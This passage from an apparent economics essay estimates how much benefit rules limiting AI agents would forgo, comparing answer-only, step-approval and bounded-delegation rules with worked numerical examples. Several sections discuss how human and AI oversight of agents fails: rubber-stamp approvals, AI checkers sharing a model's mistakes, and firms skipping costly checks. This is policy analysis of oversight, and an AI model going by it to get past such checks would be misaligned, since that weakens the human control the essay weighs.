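| 100% | 6 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 (one check) |
| 95% | 6 | 31.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 (one check) |
| 70% | 6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 29.7 (after steps 3 and 5) |
| 60% | 6 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 43.3 (after steps 2, 4 and 5) |
| 95% | 30 | 31.6 | 38.8 | 31.6 (every step) |

With five steps and six-minute checks, checking only the final letter takes more time than checking every step if the AI's success rate on each step is below about 67 percent. At 60 percent, all five steps succeed only 8 percent of the time, so she would read an average of 13 letters to get a good one.

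The bottom row shows the case where checking the letter properly means checking all five steps behind it, at 6 minutes each. The chain then saves no checking time and only adds the time needed to start again from the beginning. At 95 percent reliability, the chain saves time only if the final check takes less than about 24 minutes.

When AI is moderately reliable, a mixture works best. At 70 percent reliability, checking after the third and fifth steps is better than either extreme, and the bounded-delegation rule allows it. Firms can easily find the cheapest arrangement by computer. Demirer and colleagues show that the computing time grows only with the square of the number of steps.

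These formulas also give a rough guide to what step approval keeps when AI is nearly perfect. For n similar steps, the share of the time saved is n(t_M − t_A) / (n·t_M − t_A). As the sequence gets longer, this approaches

1 − t_A / t_M

If a step takes 30 minutes by hand and checking it takes 6, step approval keeps about 80 percent of the time that full automation would save, however capable AI becomes. If checking takes 15 minutes, approval keeps about half. If checking takes as long as doing the work, approval keeps none, which is roughly what happened in the enzyme search.

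Demirer and colleagues point out that the gains from better AI can come in jumps. In one of their examples, with one hard step and one easy step, the firm has no reason to chain the steps until AI quality reaches about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Until then, the firm loses nothing by requiring approval of each step. At 0.97, by the same formulas, a firm with that rule would keep only about 60 percent of the time savings. A company that noticed no loss from step approval might therefore notice a large one after the next model came out.

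The cost also depends on where the AI steps fall in the sequence. If AI can do only the second and fourth steps of a job, a person already does the work between them, and requiring her to check each AI step may cost little or nothing. The cost is greatest when many steps that AI can do come one after another.

### What the final check has to catch

Step approval does far worse in another of the paper's examples. Three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes by hand. AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time, and each attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes of her time. If she has to check each step separately, her fastest option is to do the first two by hand and give AI the last, which takes 35.4 minutes on average. A chain of all three takes 15.6. Since the whole job takes 39 minutes by hand, step approval keeps only 15 percent of the time the chain would save. The chain includes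 the middle step, even though she is faster at it by hand, because doing it herself would break the chain.

This result relies on the strong assumption that a 4-minute check of the chain's final output will reveal any mistake in the first step, which takes 25 minutes to check by itself. That can be true in software, where an early mistake may make the finished program crash. It is less likely with the data scientist's report, which could read well even if AI had used last year's data. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time could grow with the length of the chain, but reply that a longer chain is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately.

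The greater worry is that a final check may miss mistakes. Suppose the analyst catches 80 percent of mistakes when she checks each step but only half when she sees just the letter. With step approval, about 5 percent of the letters she accepts contain a mistake, compared with 13 percent with the chain. The chain still saves her 24 minutes per letter, so it saves time overall if each mistake takes less than about five hours to fix. If a mistake does more harm than that, for example by leading to a lawsuit, she should check every step.

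A mixed rule could give up much less of the benefit. If she had to approve the work once before AI did something hard to undo and again at the end, a letter would take her about 13.7 minutes under the original assumptions, and she would keep 96 percent of the time saved by the chain. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, similarly argue that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, need stricter controls than drafting. They also note that monitoring high-stakes work can cost so much that hiring a person becomes cheaper than using AI.

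### Evidence that AI works in chains

Demirer and colleagues test the model against data on how people use AI. One set of tests uses O*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model to arrange them. Their records of which tasks people do with AI come from Anthropic's Economic Index. Another set of tests uses 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had already written down in order.

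Steps done by AI tend to come next to each other. The average run of AI steps is 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the steps are shuffled at random. A task is also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it is, even when comparing similar tasks or related occupations. Tasks two places away make almost no difference.

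The model also predicts that firms use less AI when the steps that suit it are scattered. The business processes fit this prediction, but the occupations show no clear effect. Demirer and colleagues think this may be because the order of the occupational tasks is only a guess. They say all these results are associations and don't show causation.

The tests also can't show how often people skip checks. The researchers count a step as done by AI whether Anthropic's data class it as automation or augmentation, so somebody may have checked every step in a run. The average run was 1.45 steps long, so most runs were a single step, and step approval would have changed little about those. But the underlying records, which Anthropic published in 2025, come from conversations with its chatbot. Coding agents now take around ten actions per prompt, so today's runs are probably longer.

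### Why companies may skip the check

In the chain model, companies always want at least one check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will increasingly deploy AI's work with none. Their reason is that automation keeps getting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking still depends on people. They write the cost of verifying a task as

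c_H = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes for the true result to become clear, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show up, and the checker is responsible for it all that time. Experience helps because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula, so better AI doesn't directly make human checks cheaper.

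A company automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, and it pays for a check only when the check costs less than it will spend on safety. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Suppose AI drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer charges $200 to check it. If 2 percent of drafts have a serious fault that would cost the company $5,000, checking saves the company an average of only $100 per contract, which is less than the lawyer's fee, so it skips the check. If the fault would also cost customers $15,000, the check would prevent an average combined loss of $400 per contract, and society would be better off with it.

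They expect the gap to widen. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer people learn to spot AI's mistakes. In their simplest model, halving the practice people get eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification if wages stay the same. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes the next task cheaper to automate. More simulated practice could slow the loss of expertise, and making companies liable for harm would give them a reason to spend more on checks.

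Demirer and colleagues suggest that a chain may let a company hire one less-skilled person to verify the final output, while Catalini and colleagues expect verification to need scarce and expensive experts. Both could be right, since almost anyone can check the dates on a hotel booking, but only an engineer can judge the design of a bridge. Approving each step would then cost the most in fields where each step needs a different expert.

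Catalini and colleagues' paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't measure what verification costs. It also treats unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful output, which is too harsh, since 77 percent of the letters in the analyst's example would be right even if nobody checked them. Still, the argument affects the estimate of what a restriction forgoes. If a company's unchecked contracts lead to expensive disputes, those costs reduce the benefit of unrestricted agents. A compulsory check on the $2 contract would cost $200 and prevent an average loss of $400, so the forgone benefit would be negative. For tasks in which mistakes do little harm, the same rule would waste the lawyer's time.

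Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples of work that is cheap to check. Proofs are a good example when a computer can verify them. Protein folding is a weaker one, because laboratories still run experiments to confirm the predicted shapes. For other work, they expect companies to check only a sample. The bounded-delegation rule allows sampling, but step approval does not.

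### Letting AI do the checking

Another AI could check each step and send mistakes back without taking up anybody's time. In the analyst's example, this would help most when AI is unreliable. Suppose the AI succeeds at each step only 60 percent of the time, and an AI checker catches 80 percent of the failures and never rejects good work. A step that passes the checker then has an 88 percent chance of being right. One human check at the end takes 11.2 minutes per letter instead of 77.2, and a human check at every step takes 34 minutes instead of 50, so checking only at the end goes from the slower option to much the faster one.

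This result depends on a good checker. If the checker caught only 20 percent of the failures, one check at the end would take 51 minutes and checking every step would take 46. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may be poor in this way, because two models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the first model misreads a contract, the second may misread it too and approve the result. A company that then dropped its human checks would have little idea how many of the approvals were right.

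They assume this effect is large but don't measure it. The trial by Kirgis and colleagues gives some evidence that AI reviewers can find faults in another AI's work. Checks that don't rely on a similar model are safer. A test that runs the code, or a proof checker, won't accept a mistake just because it sounds plausible.

AI checkers don't remove the time added by a step-approval rule, because the rule requires a person to approve each step. In the example with the good checker, step approval still takes three times as long as a single final check and keeps 84 percent of the time saved. AI checkers help more under the bounded-delegation rule, because they can check the steps in between and a person can check at the end.

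### Approving without checking

These calculations assume that a person who approves a step has examined it. Suppose the analyst gets bored and spends 30 seconds on each approval, accepting whatever she sees. Five approvals would take 2.5 minutes, less than the 7.8 minutes of the chain with one proper check. 23 percent of her letters would contain a mistake, as many as if nobody had looked, but a company that measured only her time would conclude that step approval costs almost nothing.

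Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They don't give a number, and expect it to differ between fields. The radiologists who became less accurate with CheXpert show that human review doesn't always improve a decision. Careful review also gets harder as the volume of work grows, and the 802 developers doubled the number of code changes that needed review.

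Fewer checks may therefore catch more mistakes. Suppose the analyst has about 15 minutes for each letter, and AI is right 95 percent of the time at each step. If she spent 3 minutes skimming each of the five steps and caught only 20 percent of the mistakes, about 19 percent of the letters she accepted would be wrong. If she instead spent 12 minutes reading the finished letter and its supporting documents and caught 80 percent of the mistakes, fewer than 6 percent would be wrong. But the single check would come too late if AI had already sent the letter.

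## Add up the forgone benefit for a whole economy

If a rule keeps 80 percent of the benefit in one kind of work and 30 percent in another, the overall figure depends on how much each kind of work matters. For a whole economy, the calculation is

share lost = 1 − Σ (weight of each kind of benefit × share kept)

The weight of each kind of work is its share of A, the total benefit with agents, so the weights add up to 1.

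Suppose a rule keeps 90 percent of the benefit in science, medicine and forecasting and 50 percent in all other work. If the three fields provide 60 percent of the total benefit, the rule keeps 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 percent, and loses 26 percent. The table also shows what happens if the three fields provide only 20 percent of the total, or if other work keeps only 20 percent of its benefit.

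| Weight of the three fields / other work | Share lost if other work keeps 50% | Share lost if other work keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 26% | 38% |
| 20/80 | 42% | 66% |

People keep most of the benefits in every case but the last. Even if only 20 percent of the benefit from other work remains, people keep most of the total as long as the three fields provide more than about 43 percent of it.

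### The sum with the field estimates

The shares kept in the earlier sections are lower for science and higher for office work than in this example. The next table puts them into the formula, splitting the 60 percent into 25 for science, 25 for medicine and 10 for forecasting, and the 20 percent into 8, 8 and 4. Each field has two sets of internal weights. The columns headed "agents matter less" use the first set, and those headed "agents matter more" use the second, which puts more of the value where agents help most, for example because they have learned to run whole research projects.

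| Share lost | Agents matter less, 60/40 | Agents matter less, 20/80 | Agents matter more, 60/40 | Agents matter more, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 22–46% | 25–50% | 37–61% | 43–68% |
| Step-approval | 16–39% | 18–43% | 27–52% | 32–60% |
| Bounded-delegation | 1–11% | 2–12% | 5–22% | 7–26% |

Under bounded delegation, most of the benefit remains in every column. Under the answer-only rule, most of it remains in the first two columns, though only barely at the worst end of the second. In the last two columns, most of it may or may not remain.

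The weight given to office work matters less than the first example suggested. Raising it from 40 to 80 percent adds at most about 7 points to the loss, because the answer-only rule also loses a lot in science and forecasting. Moving from "agents matter less" to "agents matter more" adds 15 to 18 points under that rule. So people who disagree about the forgone benefit probably disagree more about what agents will be able to do than about whether science matters more than office work.

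The ends of these ranges are unlikely, because every judgment would have to be wrong in the same direction. All the figures assume that predictors are as capable as agents.

### How economists find the weights

Nobody has measured these weights, and the method that comes closest is growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources. One of its basic results, Hulten's theorem, is that making a task more efficient raises total output in proportion to the task's share of the economy's costs. If a task takes up a share s of wages and AI makes people x times as fast at it, the gain is roughly s × ln(x).

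Suppose office tasks account for 20 percent of wages and research tasks for 2 percent, and AI triples the speed of both. The gains are 0.22 and 0.022, so office work gets 91 percent of the combined weight. But this calculation gives research too little weight. It counts only the researchers' time that AI saves, and leaves out what a new drug is worth to patients and what other inventors do with a discovery.

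The economist Daron Acemoglu made a calculation of this kind in 2024. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports his conclusion that AI may add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain). Aghion and Bunel used the same general approach but questioned some of his inputs, and got 0.7 points, at least seven times his estimate.

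Anthropic's economists have tried to estimate AI's economy-wide benefit from records of how people use Claude. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without AI, then weighted the time saved by wages. They first projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. Because Claude often fails, they then multiplied the savings on each task by its success rate, which lowered the projection to 1.2 points based on chat conversations and 1.0 based on requests from customers' own programs.

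That 1.0 would still return US productivity growth to its rate in the late 1990s and early 2000s. But the figure is uncertain, partly because it includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. When Appel and colleagues included tasks that appeared as few as 15 times, the original 1.8 rose to about 5. The figure also relies on Claude's own guesses of the time saved, which are very large. On average, Claude judged that AI made people 12 times as fast at college-level requests in chat.

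We can learn little about agents from the projection. The data from customers' programs consist of single exchanges, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* points out that the records don't track agents separately. The 1.8 points are therefore closer to an estimate of R under a fairly strict rule than of A.

One finding in the same data supports keeping people involved. In the program data, Claude's success rate falls to 50 percent for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, extending the trend puts that point at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a conversation break the task into steps and correct Claude along the way. People also choose which tasks to bring to a chat, which may explain some of the gap.

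The size of A matters as much as the share lost. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to its growth, a rule that loses 30 percent of the benefit costs about $90 billion a year by the tenth year. The same rule costs $650 billion a year at 0.7 points and almost $1.8 trillion at 1.8 points. The growth rates aren't all measured the same way, but that explains only a small part of the spread.

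### Whether research or ordinary work matters more

Many AI executives talk as if most of AI's value will come from research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. The essay lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in their 2025 Epoch essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary and critique of their argument, they estimate that R&D has contributed only about 20 percent of labor productivity growth, which would support the 20/80 weights. Their essay adds that researchers' jobs are hard to automate because most of the work isn't reasoning and depends instead on agency, on handling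 images and other kinds of data, and on staying coherent over long stretches of work. It argues that by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it could do most other jobs too, and those jobs would be worth far more in total.

This is a good reason to give office work a large weight, but it doesn't show that research needs agents. Without doing a biologist's whole job, AlphaFold removed a step that took months or years. The 20 percent also comes from a period when people did the research, and it measures productivity, which misses most health gains. Someone who counts health at its full value could reasonably give the three fields 40 percent or more.

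### When the slowest task limits growth

The formula for the share of benefits lost adds up benefits as if each kind of work contributed separately. But most products need several kinds of work, so the slowest kind can limit the gain, as it did with software releases.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 1, the Hulten calculation holds. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one gives only finite output. At σ = 0.5, if AI makes a share s of the work x times as fast, output grows by a factor of

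1 / (1 − s + s/x)

Suppose AI can speed up 20 percent of the work in an economy, with agents making that part 10 times as fast and answer-only AI making it 3 times as fast. With σ at 1, agents raise output by 58 percent and answer-only AI raises it by 25 percent, so 42 percent of the agents' gain remains under the rule. With σ at 0.5, the gains are 22 percent and 15 percent, and 70 percent remains. Bottlenecks reduce both gains, but they reduce the agents' gain more, because the other 80 percent of the work limits how much the extra speed can raise output.

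In their main projections, Appel and colleagues found that an elasticity of 0.5 within each job, together with Claude's failures, reduced the gain to 0.8 points a year for chat and 0.6 for programs. With an elasticity of 1.5, where workers can shift toward whatever AI does best, the gain rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before counting failures. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, their chain model of individual firms also adds up to an economy-wide function with a constant elasticity.

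*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) links tasks even more tightly. In its model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. The model also assumes that a worker who hands a task to a machine spends the time saved on the remaining tasks. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

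Through this mechanism, human checks can take away a larger share of AI's gain in output than of the time it saves. Suppose a manager has ten hours for five tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time she spends on it. AI takes over two tasks at their present quality, which leaves her 3.3 hours for each of the other three instead of 2. Output, the product of the five qualities, rises to 4.6 times its old level. If a rule makes her spend an hour checking each AI task, she has 2.7 hours for each of the others, and output rises to only 2.4 times its old level. The rule preserves half of the time saved but only 38 percent of the gain in output. Real quality rarely rises in proportion to time, so the true difference is probably smaller.

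Critics of restrictions have a stronger argument from history. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the country would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines, whose productivity at a task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

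A permanent answer-only rule would resemble that freeze for any task that needs a model's judgment at every step. It would otherwise be milder, since people could still use robots and ordinary programs, including those written by AI. The 87 percent also depends on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks businesses had automated in which years, a step they call "heroic".

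In their simulations of the future, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which in practice means that growth becomes extremely fast some time before then. Growth explodes only when machines have taken over the last tasks that depend on people. The dates are uncertain even within the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. The March 29 draft, dated less than three weeks after his essay, includes a warning that its numbers may change again.

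Other models predict faster growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and finds that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. It also lists regulation among the things that could keep growth from rising by an order of magnitude.

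The answer would be very different if agents caused explosive growth. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without advanced AI, 3 percent with restricted AI and 30 percent with agents. After ten years it would be 1.22, 1.34 or 13.8 times its present size, so restricted AI would provide only about 1 percent of the extra output that agents would. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, but even if each doubling of income counted equally, restricted AI would provide only 4 percent of the benefit.

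An answer-only rule makes people a permanent weak link. The loss is limited while other tasks still need people, but once no other task does, the rule may prevent the explosion entirely. Bounded delegation would be a much looser limit, though someone would still have to set each task.

### Temporary restrictions

Most of the loss from a temporary restriction comes from any delay that remains after it ends. Suppose the yearly benefit of AI with agents grows steadily from zero over twenty years, and a restriction halves it for the first three. If the country catches up immediately afterwards, it loses only about 1 percent of the twenty-year total, because the benefit in those first years is small. But if the benefit stays three years behind schedule throughout the twenty years, the country loses 28 percent.

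Which of these is closer depends on what the restriction covers. If companies could keep developing agents in laboratories while businesses prepared to use them, catching up might take months. If the restriction also stopped developers from training agents, they would have to start that work when it ended, and businesses would need time to learn how to delegate and check the results.

### If agents speed up AI research

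The delay could grow if agents help build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. But improvements also get harder to find. They examine under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips.

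They measure capability with Epoch's capability index and find that the acceleration needs

return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The figure of 6.5 comes from past data on computing power and index scores, and implies that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. The estimated return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For each one-point gain in the index to lead to another, it therefore has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. That makes algorithms 15 percent more efficient in the long run, which adds 0.15 × 6.5, or about one point.

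Current AI seems to fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

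The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. It uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Another listed estimate, which covers the whole process of building a model, is ten times a year. Using that figure in the same formula, with research effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which current AI would already exceed. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

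An answer-only rule could increase the forgone benefit by slowing AI progress, even if the loop never sustains itself. At 9 percent, one point of progress from new chips or researchers leads to about 0.56 more points, which lead to 0.31 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. If the rule halved AI's help with research, the total would be about 1.4, and AI would improve at about 61 percent of the speed it would have with agents. A rule that kept 60 percent of the benefit at equal ability would then keep about 37 percent, if benefits rise in proportion to ability. The halving is an assumption, and the effect takes years to build up. Exempting AI companies' own research would avoid most of this loss, but it would let agents speed up AI progress.

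Faster AI research might also benefit the rest of the economy less than expected. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities, such as optimizing code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the result quickly. The abilities that most jobs need could improve more slowly, perhaps because of a lack of data. In that case, agents would lead to many solved mathematical problems but a smaller improvement in work such as customer service. Shortages of computing power could slow progress in both kinds of ability.

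### From gross to net benefits

The forgone benefit is a gross figure. A net figure would also include harm to outsiders, the lost output of people who can't find new work, and the risk of catastrophe.

Catalini and colleagues argue that unchecked agents can raise measured activity while the useful part of the output falls. They call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy". National accounts would count some of this harm as growth. For example, if an agent's faulty contracts lead to lawsuits, the legal fees add to GDP.

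The gain from replacing workers depends on whether they find other work. In the earlier example of the virtual employee, society gained $50,000 a year if the displaced worker soon found equally valuable work and lost $10,000 if she found none. If a share u of displaced workers find no work, the average gain is $50,000 − $60,000 × u. That is $32,000 when u is 30 percent, and it falls to zero when u reaches about 83 percent.

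Most of the pay that workers lose goes to employers or customers, so subtracting all of it from the total would be a mistake. A government may still care more about a clerk's lost wages than about a shareholder's gain. Gans and Goldfarb show that labor income can rise when machines take over only part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. A rule that keeps people on some steps might therefore protect their pay, even though it reduces total output.

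Rapid change also has drawbacks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the cost of moving workers between jobs rises with the pace of technological change, and that laws and regulators may fall behind. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. A chemical plant produces nothing unless every part works, so a saboteur only has to break one part to stop it. Jones's own example is that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

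A restriction is worth its cost if

Δp × H > (1 − k) × A − E − U

Here Δp is how much the restriction reduces the probability of a catastrophe, H is the cost of the catastrophe, and k is the share of the benefit the restriction keeps. E is the ordinary harm to outsiders that the restriction prevents, and U is the output it saves by keeping people employed who would otherwise find no work.

Suppose that A is $20 trillion over ten years and a catastrophe would cost $600 trillion, about five years of world output. An answer-only rule that keeps 60 percent of A forgoes $8 trillion. If it also prevents $1 trillion of ordinary harm and saves $1 trillion of output, its net cost is $6 trillion, and it has to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point to break even. A bounded-delegation rule that keeps 90 percent, prevents half as much harm and saves half as much output has a net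 cost of $1 trillion, so it has to reduce the probability by only 0.17 points. The answer-only rule would have to reduce the probability by 0.83 points more than the bounded-delegation rule to justify its extra cost.

All of these numbers are invented, and the result changes a great deal with A. If agents would bring explosive growth worth $200 trillion and the answer-only rule kept only 10 percent of it, the rule would need to reduce the probability by 30 points, ignoring E and U. But someone who thinks no sum of money could compensate for billions of deaths would accept almost any reduction as enough. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, but it shows which numbers the two sides would have to agree on.

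### Mistakes in the adding up

Double counting is easy because the categories overlap. A new drug is both a scientific discovery and a medical benefit, and the company that developed it also saved money on office work. Suppose science, medicine and forecasting seem to be worth 60 and other work 40, but 10 of the 60 is the same set of drugs counted twice. If 90 percent of the first group's benefit and 20 percent of the second's can be kept without agents, counting the drugs once lowers the overall share kept from 62 to 59 percent. Delays can be double counted too. Someone who subtracts a year because the LawZero training rule makes AI less capable, and another because less capable AI is worse at AI research, should check that the first year didn't already include the second.

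Measuring benefit by revenue can bias the comparison against answers. Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies' revenue is likely only a small share of the value they create. They cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The results imply that the value to users substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. Chatbots mostly give answers, which every rule allows. If companies charge businesses close to what agents' work is worth, but charge consumers much less than answers are worth, revenue makes A look more dependent on agents than it is.

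Today's agents are also a poor guide to future ones. In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On that evidence alone, A would be close to zero and no restriction would forgo much benefit, but the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

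Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, the attempts on Erdős's conjectures that cost Epoch more than $220,000 would cost about $3,400 in three years. Human checks don't get cheaper in the same way. Suppose a task now costs $90 in computing and $10 in checking. A rule that requires another $10 check raises the total cost by 10 percent today. In three years the computing would cost $1.41, and the same check would raise the total by 88 percent.

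The opposite mistake is to assume that only agents will improve. Predictors will also get cheaper and better, so comparing the agents of 2030 with the chatbots of 2026 exaggerates the loss.
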